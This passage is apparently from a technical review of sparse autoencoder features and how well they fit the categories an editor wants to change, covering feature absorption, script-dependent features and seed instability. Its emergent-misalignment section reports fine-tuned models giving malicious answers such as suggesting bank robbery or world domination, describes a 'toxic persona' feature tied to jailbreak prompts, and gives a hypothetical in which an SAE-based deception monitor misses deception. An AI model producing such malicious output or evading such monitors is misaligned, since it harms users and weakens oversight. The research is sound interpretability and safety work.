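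The nested loss protects a parent only from features in later stretches. If parent and child both fall within the first 2,048 features, the cause of absorption remains. The shortest stretch is also a small SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues describe Matryoshka training as trading absorption for hedging, and they suggest balancing the two by adjusting each stretch's weight in the loss. In the parent feature's encoder, absorption subtracts some of the child's direction and hedging adds some, so with the right weights the two can cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, giving the inner stretch a weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect result. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 for each shorter stretch improved several test scores while keeping absorption low. One set of weights can't balance every parent and child, so some absorption and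 hedging remain.

Other evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it first seemed. Bussmann and colleagues also reported much better scores on two SAEBench tests of whether ablating the features for one concept leaves other concepts alone. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found both tests unreliable. When the tests ablated 500 features at a time, SAEs scored lower the more they were trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, so the fall from 0.49 to 0.05 is unaffected, but that result is little evidence about categories other than first letters.

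Artificial data provide a more direct check because the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generated activations from 16,384 features, most of them arranged in trees of parents and children, and trained SAEs with 4,096 units. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best of the five designs tested, although they reconstructed activations poorly. Their average F1 score peaked at about 0.88, while probes trained on labelled examples averaged 0.974. An editor with labels can therefore get a more complete detector from a probe than from the best of these SAEs.

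The method in *C2R* changes the penalty instead of the order of the features. An ordinary penalty looks at one input at a time. Jin and colleagues add one that looks at a feature's values across a whole batch, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. On 100 inputs with the frequencies used above, this gives

separate: √25 + √5 ≈ 7.24

merged: √20 + √10 ≈ 7.63

With the penalty added, the merged solution has the higher loss. Jin and colleagues apply the penalty only to pairs of features with similar directions, to avoid pushing unrelated features together. Their proof that it discourages absorption requires the parent to be strong enough relative to the child's own part, which was true for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their SAEs. They report less splitting and absorption without the loss of reconstruction quality that Matryoshka training causes.

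### What absorption does to an edit

The two-feature example shows how an edit goes wrong. After absorption, the SAE has a parent feature with direction p and a merged feature that combines p and c equally. Each row below gives the activation after a different edit.

| Edit | Input p becomes | Input p + c becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Set the parent feature to zero | 0 | p + c |
| Set the merged feature to zero | p | 0 |
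| Set both features to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp the parent feature to 3 | 3p | 4p + c |
| Remove the component along p | 0 | c |

The last row is relevant to an editor who wants to remove the parent and keep everything else. Setting the parent feature to zero removes the parent in ordinary cases but not in absorbed ones, so the model would still have the information that "short" starts with S. Setting the merged feature to zero as well removes the child along with the parent. With real features, the damage could be wider. Chanin and colleagues cite earlier work in which a second SAE, trained on the directions of the first, split an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Ablating the "Einstein" feature to change the spelling information would also remove the "German" and "physicist" information.

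Strengthening a parent feature has the reverse problem. Clamping replaces the parent feature's own value, but the merged feature still adds its share of p, so absorbed cases end up with more of p than ordinary ones.

Removing the component along p works correctly for both kinds of input. In the toy model, absorption leaves the parent feature's decoder direction unchanged, so an editor can use that direction even though the feature fails to fire on some inputs where it should. In a real SAE, hedging may have mixed other properties into that direction.

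Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma-2-2B predicted for a word by editing features. They set the feature for the word's true first letter to zero, then set the feature for a randomly chosen letter to its average value on words starting with that letter. With the best SAEs, in layers 7 to 9, the model's predictions shifted substantially towards the new letter on average. But the edit succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. SAEs with 16,000 features worked better than those with 65,000. Absorption would produce both the variation between words and the better results with smaller SAEs, but the experiment did not test whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

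A k-sparse probe is little help in finding the features responsible, because a feature like "short" is active on so few of the words that start with S that adding it to the probe would hardly change the F1 score. Chanin and colleagues found the "short" feature by starting from a word that the main feature had missed and ablating the features active on it. An editor using this method needs labelled members of the category and must repeat the search for each one that the main feature misses.

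## Features that mix wording with meaning or cover more than the category

Most categories that editors want to change are defined by meaning, unlike "words that start with S", which is defined by spelling. A feature for such a category may activate on a sentence but not on its translation. To measure how often this happens, researchers need texts that have the same meaning and differ in only one other respect.

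### Serbian as a control

Serbian supplies such texts because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and fixed rules convert one script into the other without loss. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used 300 sentences from a collection of professional translations, each in English, Russian, Serbian in Latin letters and Serbian in Cyrillic. Each version also had a paraphrase, which a language model drafted and native speakers checked and corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison.

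Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token. The overlap between two texts is the Jaccard index,

J = features active in both texts / features active in at least one of them

At layer 31, a text had about 22 active features on average. The table gives the mean overlap across all layers and the number of features two texts would share at that overlap if each had 22 active features.

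| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared, out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| All of these and meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 5 |

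Changing the script made the least difference. An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase share only their content, yet they had far more features in common than unrelated sentences did, so many features respond to meaning. Their overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. The same pattern appeared with a larger dictionary, with less sparse SAEs, in two smaller Gemma models and in Llama 3.1 8B. Tokenization explains little of the difference between the scripts. Serbian takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters, but this difference accounted for only 3% of the variation in overlap.

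### What a label leaves out

A high overlap between two sets of features doesn't show that any particular feature matches its label. Karne therefore selected features that fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and kept those whose automatic label described a topic rather than a language or a written form. Karne then tested whether these features also fired on other versions of the same sentence. The miss rate is the share of cases in which they did not fire.

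| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In deeper layers, the features became more reliable on English and less reliable on Serbian. At layer 53, they missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English, and they missed Serbian in Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as the same words in Latin letters. For example, a layer-40 feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian written in Latin letters, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The gap between the scripts also grew with depth in the smaller Gemma models. In Gemma-3-1B, layer-22 features missed 54% of the Serbian versions and 6% of the English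 paraphrases.

Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text a model saw most often in training. English makes up 40–45% of web pages, Russian 6–7% and Serbian less than 0.3%. A 2016 estimate put Latin letters at about 70% of Serbian usage. The miss rates follow that order, but Karne could not compare them with Gemma's actual training data.

An automatic label does not reveal these failures because the labelling model receives only examples that strongly activate the feature, never text on which the feature should have fired but didn't. The label "Olympic athletes" can therefore summarize the examples fairly without indicating whether the feature fires on Cyrillic text. Changing the labelling model made almost no difference. With labels from a second model, the features missed Cyrillic 1.36 times as often as Latin letters at layer 53. Karne proposes drawing the examples from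 several languages but did not test this.

Some of the misses occur instead because a feature responds to more than its label describes. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and found that 92% of the labels described the feature's strongest examples at least partly. But the labelled concept was present, even partly, in only 58% of the sentences that the features had missed. For instance, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed the Cyrillic version of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. It had fired on the English and Russian versions for a reason its label didn't mention. The miss rate therefore includes cases like this as well as features that fail on some ways of writing a concept.

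The fourfold gap between English and Serbian is also an upper bound, because Karne chose features that fired on English and Russian versions of the same sentences, which favours those languages. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two Serbian scripts, since Karne used neither script to choose the features.

Reading only the last token is a more serious limitation. If a feature fired on "skier" but was inactive at the last token, Karne's method counted it as a miss. An editor who steers at every token would want to know whether a feature fires anywhere in the sentence. Karne also tried averaging over all tokens for the overlap measurements. The results kept the same order but were less clearly separated from the baselines.

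The dictionaries were also very sparse, with about 10–20 active features per token. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in sparser SAEs, so a more specific feature may have replaced the expected one in some cases. Karne raised the possibility that a more general feature fired instead, but did not examine which features were active when the expected one was inactive.

### Features for grammar and for scripts

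Grammatical categories provide stronger evidence that some features work across languages. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model built for 23 languages. They trained a separate probe for each grammatical concept in each language, such as gender in French, and found the 32 SAE features that most influenced each probe. The sets for the same concept in different languages had a Jaccard overlap of up to 0.5. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark gender.

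Ablating every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of the Llama probes to 61%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features reduced it almost as far, to 64%. The probes evidently relied on a small number of features shared by many languages. Brinkmann and colleagues also changed the grammar of the models' translations by editing such features, so the features affected the models' output as well as the probes.

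Features that identify a language can depend more on its script than on its word order. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) searched four Llama and Gemma models for neurons and SAE features that fire mainly on one language. They then converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages to Latin letters and repeated the search. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between the features for the original and converted text was mostly below 0.3, and the features for the converted text had almost none in common with the English ones. Removing the accents from romanised Hindi produced another set of features. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the features much less, and the overlap often remained above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese.

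A feature that looks like a detector for Hindi may detect only Hindi in its usual script. An editor who ablates it to stop the model from writing Hindi could leave romanised Hindi unaffected. The larger models translated romanised text well and still used largely separate features for it, so poor comprehension doesn't explain the separation.

Verma and colleagues appear to disagree with Karne about how much script matters, but they measured different things. Verma and colleagues selected language-specific units, where script should matter most, while Karne counted every active feature. Karne also points out that Hindi or Chinese romanised by a conversion program is rare in ordinary text, whereas Serbian speakers regularly use both scripts. Topic features will probably survive a change of script more often than language features.

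Some of the failures may come from the SAE's training data rather than the model. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares SAEs that differ only in whether they were trained on English or multilingual Wikipedia text. In Gemma-2-9B, the multilingual SAEs gave more reliable control over the output language and better translations. The gains in Llama 3.1 8B were smaller.

### A feature for a type of character

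A feature that covers a whole category can still be unsuitable for editing it if the feature also covers other categories. Brinkmann and colleagues found that 40.6% of the features for masculine gender and singular number were shared, compared with an average of 13.9% for all pairs of grammatical concepts. Many words, such as the French pronoun "il", express both. An editor who changes a shared feature to alter gender may therefore also alter number.

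Researchers found a much broader grouping by studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it misbehave in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer ordinary programming requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on the car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

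To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the OpenAI team used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They measured each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning, and steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most. They kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The strongest was one they called the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it fires mainly on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it fires on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, especially those in which the user asks the model to play a character.

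Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. The feature's rise after fine-tuning also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, regardless of what the training data was about.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many types of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad car advice favours any change that makes such advice more likely. Strengthening an existing malicious character does this, which reduces the training loss, but that character also recommends crimes and wants power over people. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task, which fits this explanation.

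The feature covers insecure code, harmful medical advice, criminal suggestions, villains' dialogue and requests to play an unrestricted assistant, which people would normally treat as separate categories. It is far too broad for an editor who wants to prevent only insecure code.

The same feature does not cover all of misalignment. Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce such errors. Most of the ten features concerned sarcasm or fiction, including one for sarcastic bad advice and another for scathing reviews. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated some of the sarcasm features and gave more absurd answers, while models trained on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement.

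The character feature can also become more active before any misbehaviour appears. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad.

### Is "misaligned" one category?

Part of the mismatch may come from the human category. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They scored each change on a scale from 0 (no increase over the original model) to 1 (the worst possible rate).

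Researchers usually report a single misalignment rate based on eight open-ended questions. Domingues and colleagues found that this rate tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour well, with a correlation of 0.84, but often did not show which kinds had increased. In 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, about four times what sampling error would produce. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the eight questions even though their discrimination score had risen by 0.18. Language models judged the answers, and each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so the exact scores for each behaviour may vary. Still, an editor who aims only to lower the usual rate could leave deception or discrimination largely unchanged.

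### Persona features in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for similar features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a version trained on good advice. In all four models, training on the bad advice strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay, and weakened features for refusals, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant.

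They steered the original models with 25 to 39 of these features each, and about a fifth of the features produced misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most almost never produced misalignment. The successful features did not all produce the same villain persona, and on the same prompt, three features in Gemma 2 9B produced fantasies of world domination, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilisation.

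Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most strongly. They found fictional villains and descriptions of domination, but also first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes that presented harm as self-defence. People would put a person describing abuse and a villain threatening it in different categories. Suppressing a feature that responds to both might make a model worse at discussing abuse with a victim, but Vetter and colleagues did not test this.

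The form of the text mattered as well as its content. Fine-tuning on the web documents did not produce coherent misalignment, even when they were lightly edited into answers to prompts. But when a language model wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time after training on them. The rate was 4.0% when the questions and answers were based on random documents, so much of the effect came from the content. The experiment can't show whether the rest came from the question-and-answer format or from the language model's phrasing.

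Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found another effect of form in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, which made it misaligned, and then on safe advice. The model appeared to recover after only 40 examples and then to resist further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. They still reproduced emergent misalignment, so their result mainly casts doubt on claims about how easily it can be reversed.

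Researchers also disagree about how much the persona explanation accounts for. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* criticises such explanations for relying on subjectively defined changes to a model's internals. Selecting features does involve judgment. Vetter and colleagues, for example, chose theirs partly by reading automatic labels and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in Qwen2.5, how broad the misalignment is depends on the fine-tuning method.

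In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) provides more direct evidence by looking for the character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. The differences in the model's activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. These sets had an average overlap of 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions. The directions common to all four subjects had an overlap of only 0.18 with a similar set for writing style, so style explains little of the result.

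Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data. An editor who wanted to prevent only the wider effects of a specialised skill would therefore have lost the skill too.

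## Whether the boundary belongs to the model or to the tool

The feature that missed "short" and the one that grouped villains with bad medical advice both had unexpected boundaries, but probably for different reasons. Gemma-2-2B could spell "short", so the gap came from the SAE. The villain grouping probably came from the model, because it also appeared in the behaviour of fine-tuned models and in Nadaf's directions, which did not come from an SAE. A better SAE might close a gap like the first, but it would not separate things that the model treats alike.

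The essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* gives a hypothetical case in which mistaking an SAE's features for the model's own would do harm. Someone trains an SAE on a model playing Risk and Civilization and finds a feature for strategic deception. The model's deception actually comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, with no separate feature for deception, and the deceptive moves in those two games merely cluster in one direction. A monitor that relied on the SAE feature would miss deception that came from the power dynamics feature in other settings.

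### Different seeds, different features

One check is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for Pythia-160M, using the same activations in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

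Some of the unshared features had accurate labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words. An editor who had only the other SAE might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent such citations.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for the same model, but this is the average similarity of all matched pairs, not the share that pass a threshold. They also used half as many features, took activations from a different part of the model, and chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Similarity rose with feature frequency, from 0.51 for the rarest to 0.96 for the most common.

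Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The unstable features more often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them also did less damage to the model's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their rarity.

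A feature that does not reappear in another training run may still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues generated artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The plane itself was more consistent across runs than the directions within it. In GPT-2, too, the unstable features from different seeds occupied much the same subspace. In such cases, an editor may get better results by changing the whole subspace than by relying on one feature in it.

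Agreement between seeds can also mislead, because a bias in the training objective affects every run. SAEs that penalise the sum of their feature values were the most stable in the GPT-2 comparison, with under 1% of features unstable, but that same penalty produces absorption in the earlier derivation. Published dictionaries may also not be independent of one another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed.

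### Stitching and meta-SAEs

The size of the dictionary also changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature adds information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it "novel". If the error rises, the feature duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. They call this a "reconstruction" feature and can swap it for its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

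Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers counted a feature in the larger SAE as novel if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller one was below 0.7 for GPT-2 or 0.4 for Gemma. In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 features of the smaller SAE. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the most similar features in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. A category's absence from a small SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

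Some reconstruction features were narrower versions of a single feature, but others resembled several at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small SAE could represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which would be active for a blue square. A larger SAE could have nine, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine features, although they contain no new information.

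To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 units, about four of which were active for each direction. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a post about the same work, gives the weights for the "Einstein" feature mentioned earlier:

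Einstein ≈ 0.31 science + 0.30 famous people + 0.25 astronomy + 0.21 German + 0.20 electricity and energy + 0.19 words starting with E

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so these sums leave out the other 45%. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Some parts are hard to justify, such as the Californian cities in a feature for the Android operating system. The post does not claim that the parts are the model's true building blocks. Many of the parts closely resemble features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features.

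The parts allowed a finer edit in an informal test. In the larger SAE, Tokyo and Paris each had a single feature, so exchanging those features replaced one city with the other. By changing only selected parts, the researchers made GPT-2 small favour French as Tokyo's language and the euro as its currency while still placing the city in Japan. They tested three cities and did not measure the effect on the model's other abilities.

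### Blended features

A feature can also mix categories that tend to occur together. In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues added one feature to an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that already had 8,192, then continued training. The new feature responded to style sheets in web pages. Of the existing features, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute that often introduces a link to a style sheet, lost the most of this new direction. So what the "rel" feature represented had depended on which other features the SAE had room for.

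Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) report in *Sparse but Wrong* that setting the sparsity wrongly has a similar effect. They generated data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained an SAE that allowed only five. The SAE blended correlated features and reached a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary containing exactly the right features had a higher error of 4.88 under the same limit, so training favors the wrong dictionary. In a smaller experiment, an SAE that started from the correct solution moved away from it when the limit was 1.8 active features instead of the true two.

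Features that rarely occur together blend with a negative sign. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a little of the opposite of "Harry Potter". Strengthening it would also push the model away from Harry Potter, which an editor would not expect from the feature's label. Allowing too many active features also caused blending but left many features correct, whereas allowing too few damaged all of them.

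In Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, SAEs with about 200 active features per token did best on k-sparse probing. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. But in the GPT-2 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, SAEs with 32 active features were more stable across seeds than those with 80. If the best number of active features for GPT-2 is also higher, the sparser SAEs may have consistently learned the same blended features.

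### What feature splitting shows

Suppose a small dictionary has a feature for deception, and a larger one has a feature for deception in exams. The larger dictionary may have found a finer feature that the model has. Or the model may have separate features for deception and exams, which the SAE has combined because they often occur together. In that case, the larger dictionary's general deception feature may not activate on deception in exams, even though the model still represents deception there.

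Deception in exams and deception in business would have similar directions whether they were closely related features of the model or composites that share a deception component, so their similarity can't show which they are. A better test is to enlarge the dictionary further and allow more active features. If a general deception feature had disappeared for lack of room, it should then return, but if the model has only narrow features, no general one should appear.

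Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, ran this test on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. Their SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 features. The table shows how often the main feature for the prefix "a" in one of the models, Gemini Embedding 2, fired on inputs with each of four longer prefixes.

| Features in the SAE | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
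|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 100% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 100% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 100% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own features, and each mixed the general "a" direction with a specific one. The largest SAE had a general feature as well as specific ones, and their directions were almost perpendicular. The general feature also stopped disappearing when the researchers allowed more active features in the smaller SAEs. This is good evidence that the split features were composites.

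About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 features had a match in every larger SAE, so larger dictionaries did not simply divide everything more finely. But Peng and colleagues used the features of their largest SAE as stand-ins for the true ones, and they have not tested the residual streams that editors usually change. Their theory would explain the rise of absorption with dictionary size in Gemma-2-2B as a result of SAEs having too few active features, but this remains to be shown.

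Another test would be to change the SAE's training text. A composite should split into separate features if its components no longer occur together, while a narrow feature of the model should still appear as long as the text contains examples of it. Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different collections of text and found that pairs shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions, the overlap was at most 15%. Many features therefore don't depend on one dataset, although this experiment did not distinguish composites from narrow features.

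Each account is probably right about some features. The prefix results favour composites, but the "make sure" feature added information that the smaller SAE lacked.

### Attributing a boundary to the model

A boundary that recurs across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence that the boundary belongs to the model, because an SAE and a direction computed from contrasting prompts do not have the same training penalty. The villain grouping has some support from different methods, though they were applied to different models.

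When a feature misses part of a category, a probe can show whether the model's activations still contain the information. If the probe succeeds, as it did for "short", the gap comes from the SAE. The same test could help explain why the "Olympic athletes" feature in Gemma-3-27B missed a sentence in Cyrillic. If the probe also failed, that would suggest the gap comes from the model, provided the probe had enough suitable training examples.

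Since a probe may detect information that the model does not use, an editor also needs a causal test, such as ablating the "short" feature. If every attempt to change one narrow behaviour also changes the same wider group of behaviours, the grouping more likely belongs to the model than to the tool.

A convincing label is poor evidence of whether a feature's boundary belongs to the model or to the tool. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labels for these features could still score well, but few of the features were stable across seeds.

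### Whether an editor needs the model's own features

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of what the model truly uses. Leask and colleagues likewise advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A useful decomposition is enough for many edits. Someone who wants a model to talk less about coffee can check whether changing a feature has that effect without doing other damage, and doesn't need to know whether training the SAE with another seed would have produced the same feature.

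A dictionary can be useful without being reproducible. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction and probing, but only 2% of its features strictly matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, therefore recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

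Song and colleagues object that steering and unlearning assume a well-defined target, and that researchers must label every new dictionary from scratch if the features keep changing. This objection is strongest when an edit must work on untested cases. In the two-game example, the deception feature could pass every test on Risk and Civilization and still fail elsewhere. Safety edits often have to cover untested cases, so whether the model uses the feature matters more for them.

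An editor can reduce the dependence on seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary, which reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Pooling would not remove absorption or blending if all the original SAEs had them.

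## Measuring the match before an edit

Before changing the model, an editor can measure how closely a feature follows a category by comparing the feature's activation on each labelled case with the label. The cases used for the final score must be different from those used to choose the feature, because in a dictionary of 65,000 features, a few will fit almost any small set of labels by chance.

### A worked example

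Suppose an editor collects 10,000 inputs, 500 of which are about birds. A feature fires on 460 of the 10,000, and 400 of those are about birds.

| | About birds | Not about birds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 400 | 60 | 460 |
| Feature does not fire | 100 | 9,440 | 9,540 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Precision is 400/460, or 0.87, and recall is 400/500, or 0.80, which gives an F1 score of 0.83. Another common score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of inputs in both sets by the number in at least one:

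IoU = 400 / (400 + 60 + 100) ≈ 0.71

Intersection over union (IoU) is the Jaccard index that Karne used to compare sets of features. Bau and colleagues used it in Network Dissection, a 2017 method for comparing neurons in image models with hand-labelled pixels. IoU equals F1/(2 − F1), so both scores rank features in the same order and an editor needs only one of them.

Accuracy is much less useful here. The feature is right on 98.4% of inputs, but a feature that never fired would be right on 95%. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scores for this weakness. They took the correct labels for a unit and either removed half of them at random or added an equal number of wrong ones. A sound score should fall in both cases, but accuracy often barely moved. The same was often true of the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when they added wrong labels to a rare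 category. AUC is the chance that a random member of the category gets a higher value than a random non-member.

F1, IoU and the correlation between activations and labels passed both checks. On neurons whose function was already known, correlation identified the right description more reliably than F1 or IoU (0.88 against 0.81, where 1 is perfect), probably because those two ignore how strongly a neuron fires.

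Precision also depends on how common the category is in the test set. The feature in the example fires on 60 of 9,500 inputs that aren't about birds, or 0.63%. In a balanced test set with 500 inputs of each kind, it would make about three such errors and have a precision of 0.99. In ordinary text, where perhaps 50 inputs in 10,000 are about birds, it would fire correctly on 40 and wrongly on about 63, for a precision of 0.39. An editor who wants to know how much unrelated text an edit will affect should therefore test on the mixture of text the model will process.

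### Where the misses fall

The same recall can describe very different features. Both features below fire on 400 of the 500 bird inputs.

| Kind of bird | Inputs | Feature A fires on | Feature B fires on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songbirds | 250 | 250 | 200 |
| Birds of prey | 150 | 150 | 120 |
| Penguins | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Features A and B both have an overall recall of 0.80 on bird inputs, but B misses a fifth of every kind of bird, while A misses all the penguins. Ablating A would leave the model's writing about penguins unchanged. Overall recall doesn't show this gap, and it could be as high as 0.99 if penguins made up only 1% of the bird inputs, so an editor should report recall for each subtype.

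Each subtype needs enough cases. If a feature fires on none of 100 penguin inputs, its true recall on penguins is very probably below 3%. If it fires on none of five, its true recall could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level.

Editors should also break scores down by wording, because a feature may miss a category in some languages or scripts but not others, as Karne's did. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on GPT-2 with one unit reserved for each of six relations, such as "birth city" and "university". On test questions that followed the training templates, the most active of these units was always the correct one. On new templates, with phrases such as "alma mater" in place of "university", it was correct 91.2% of the time.

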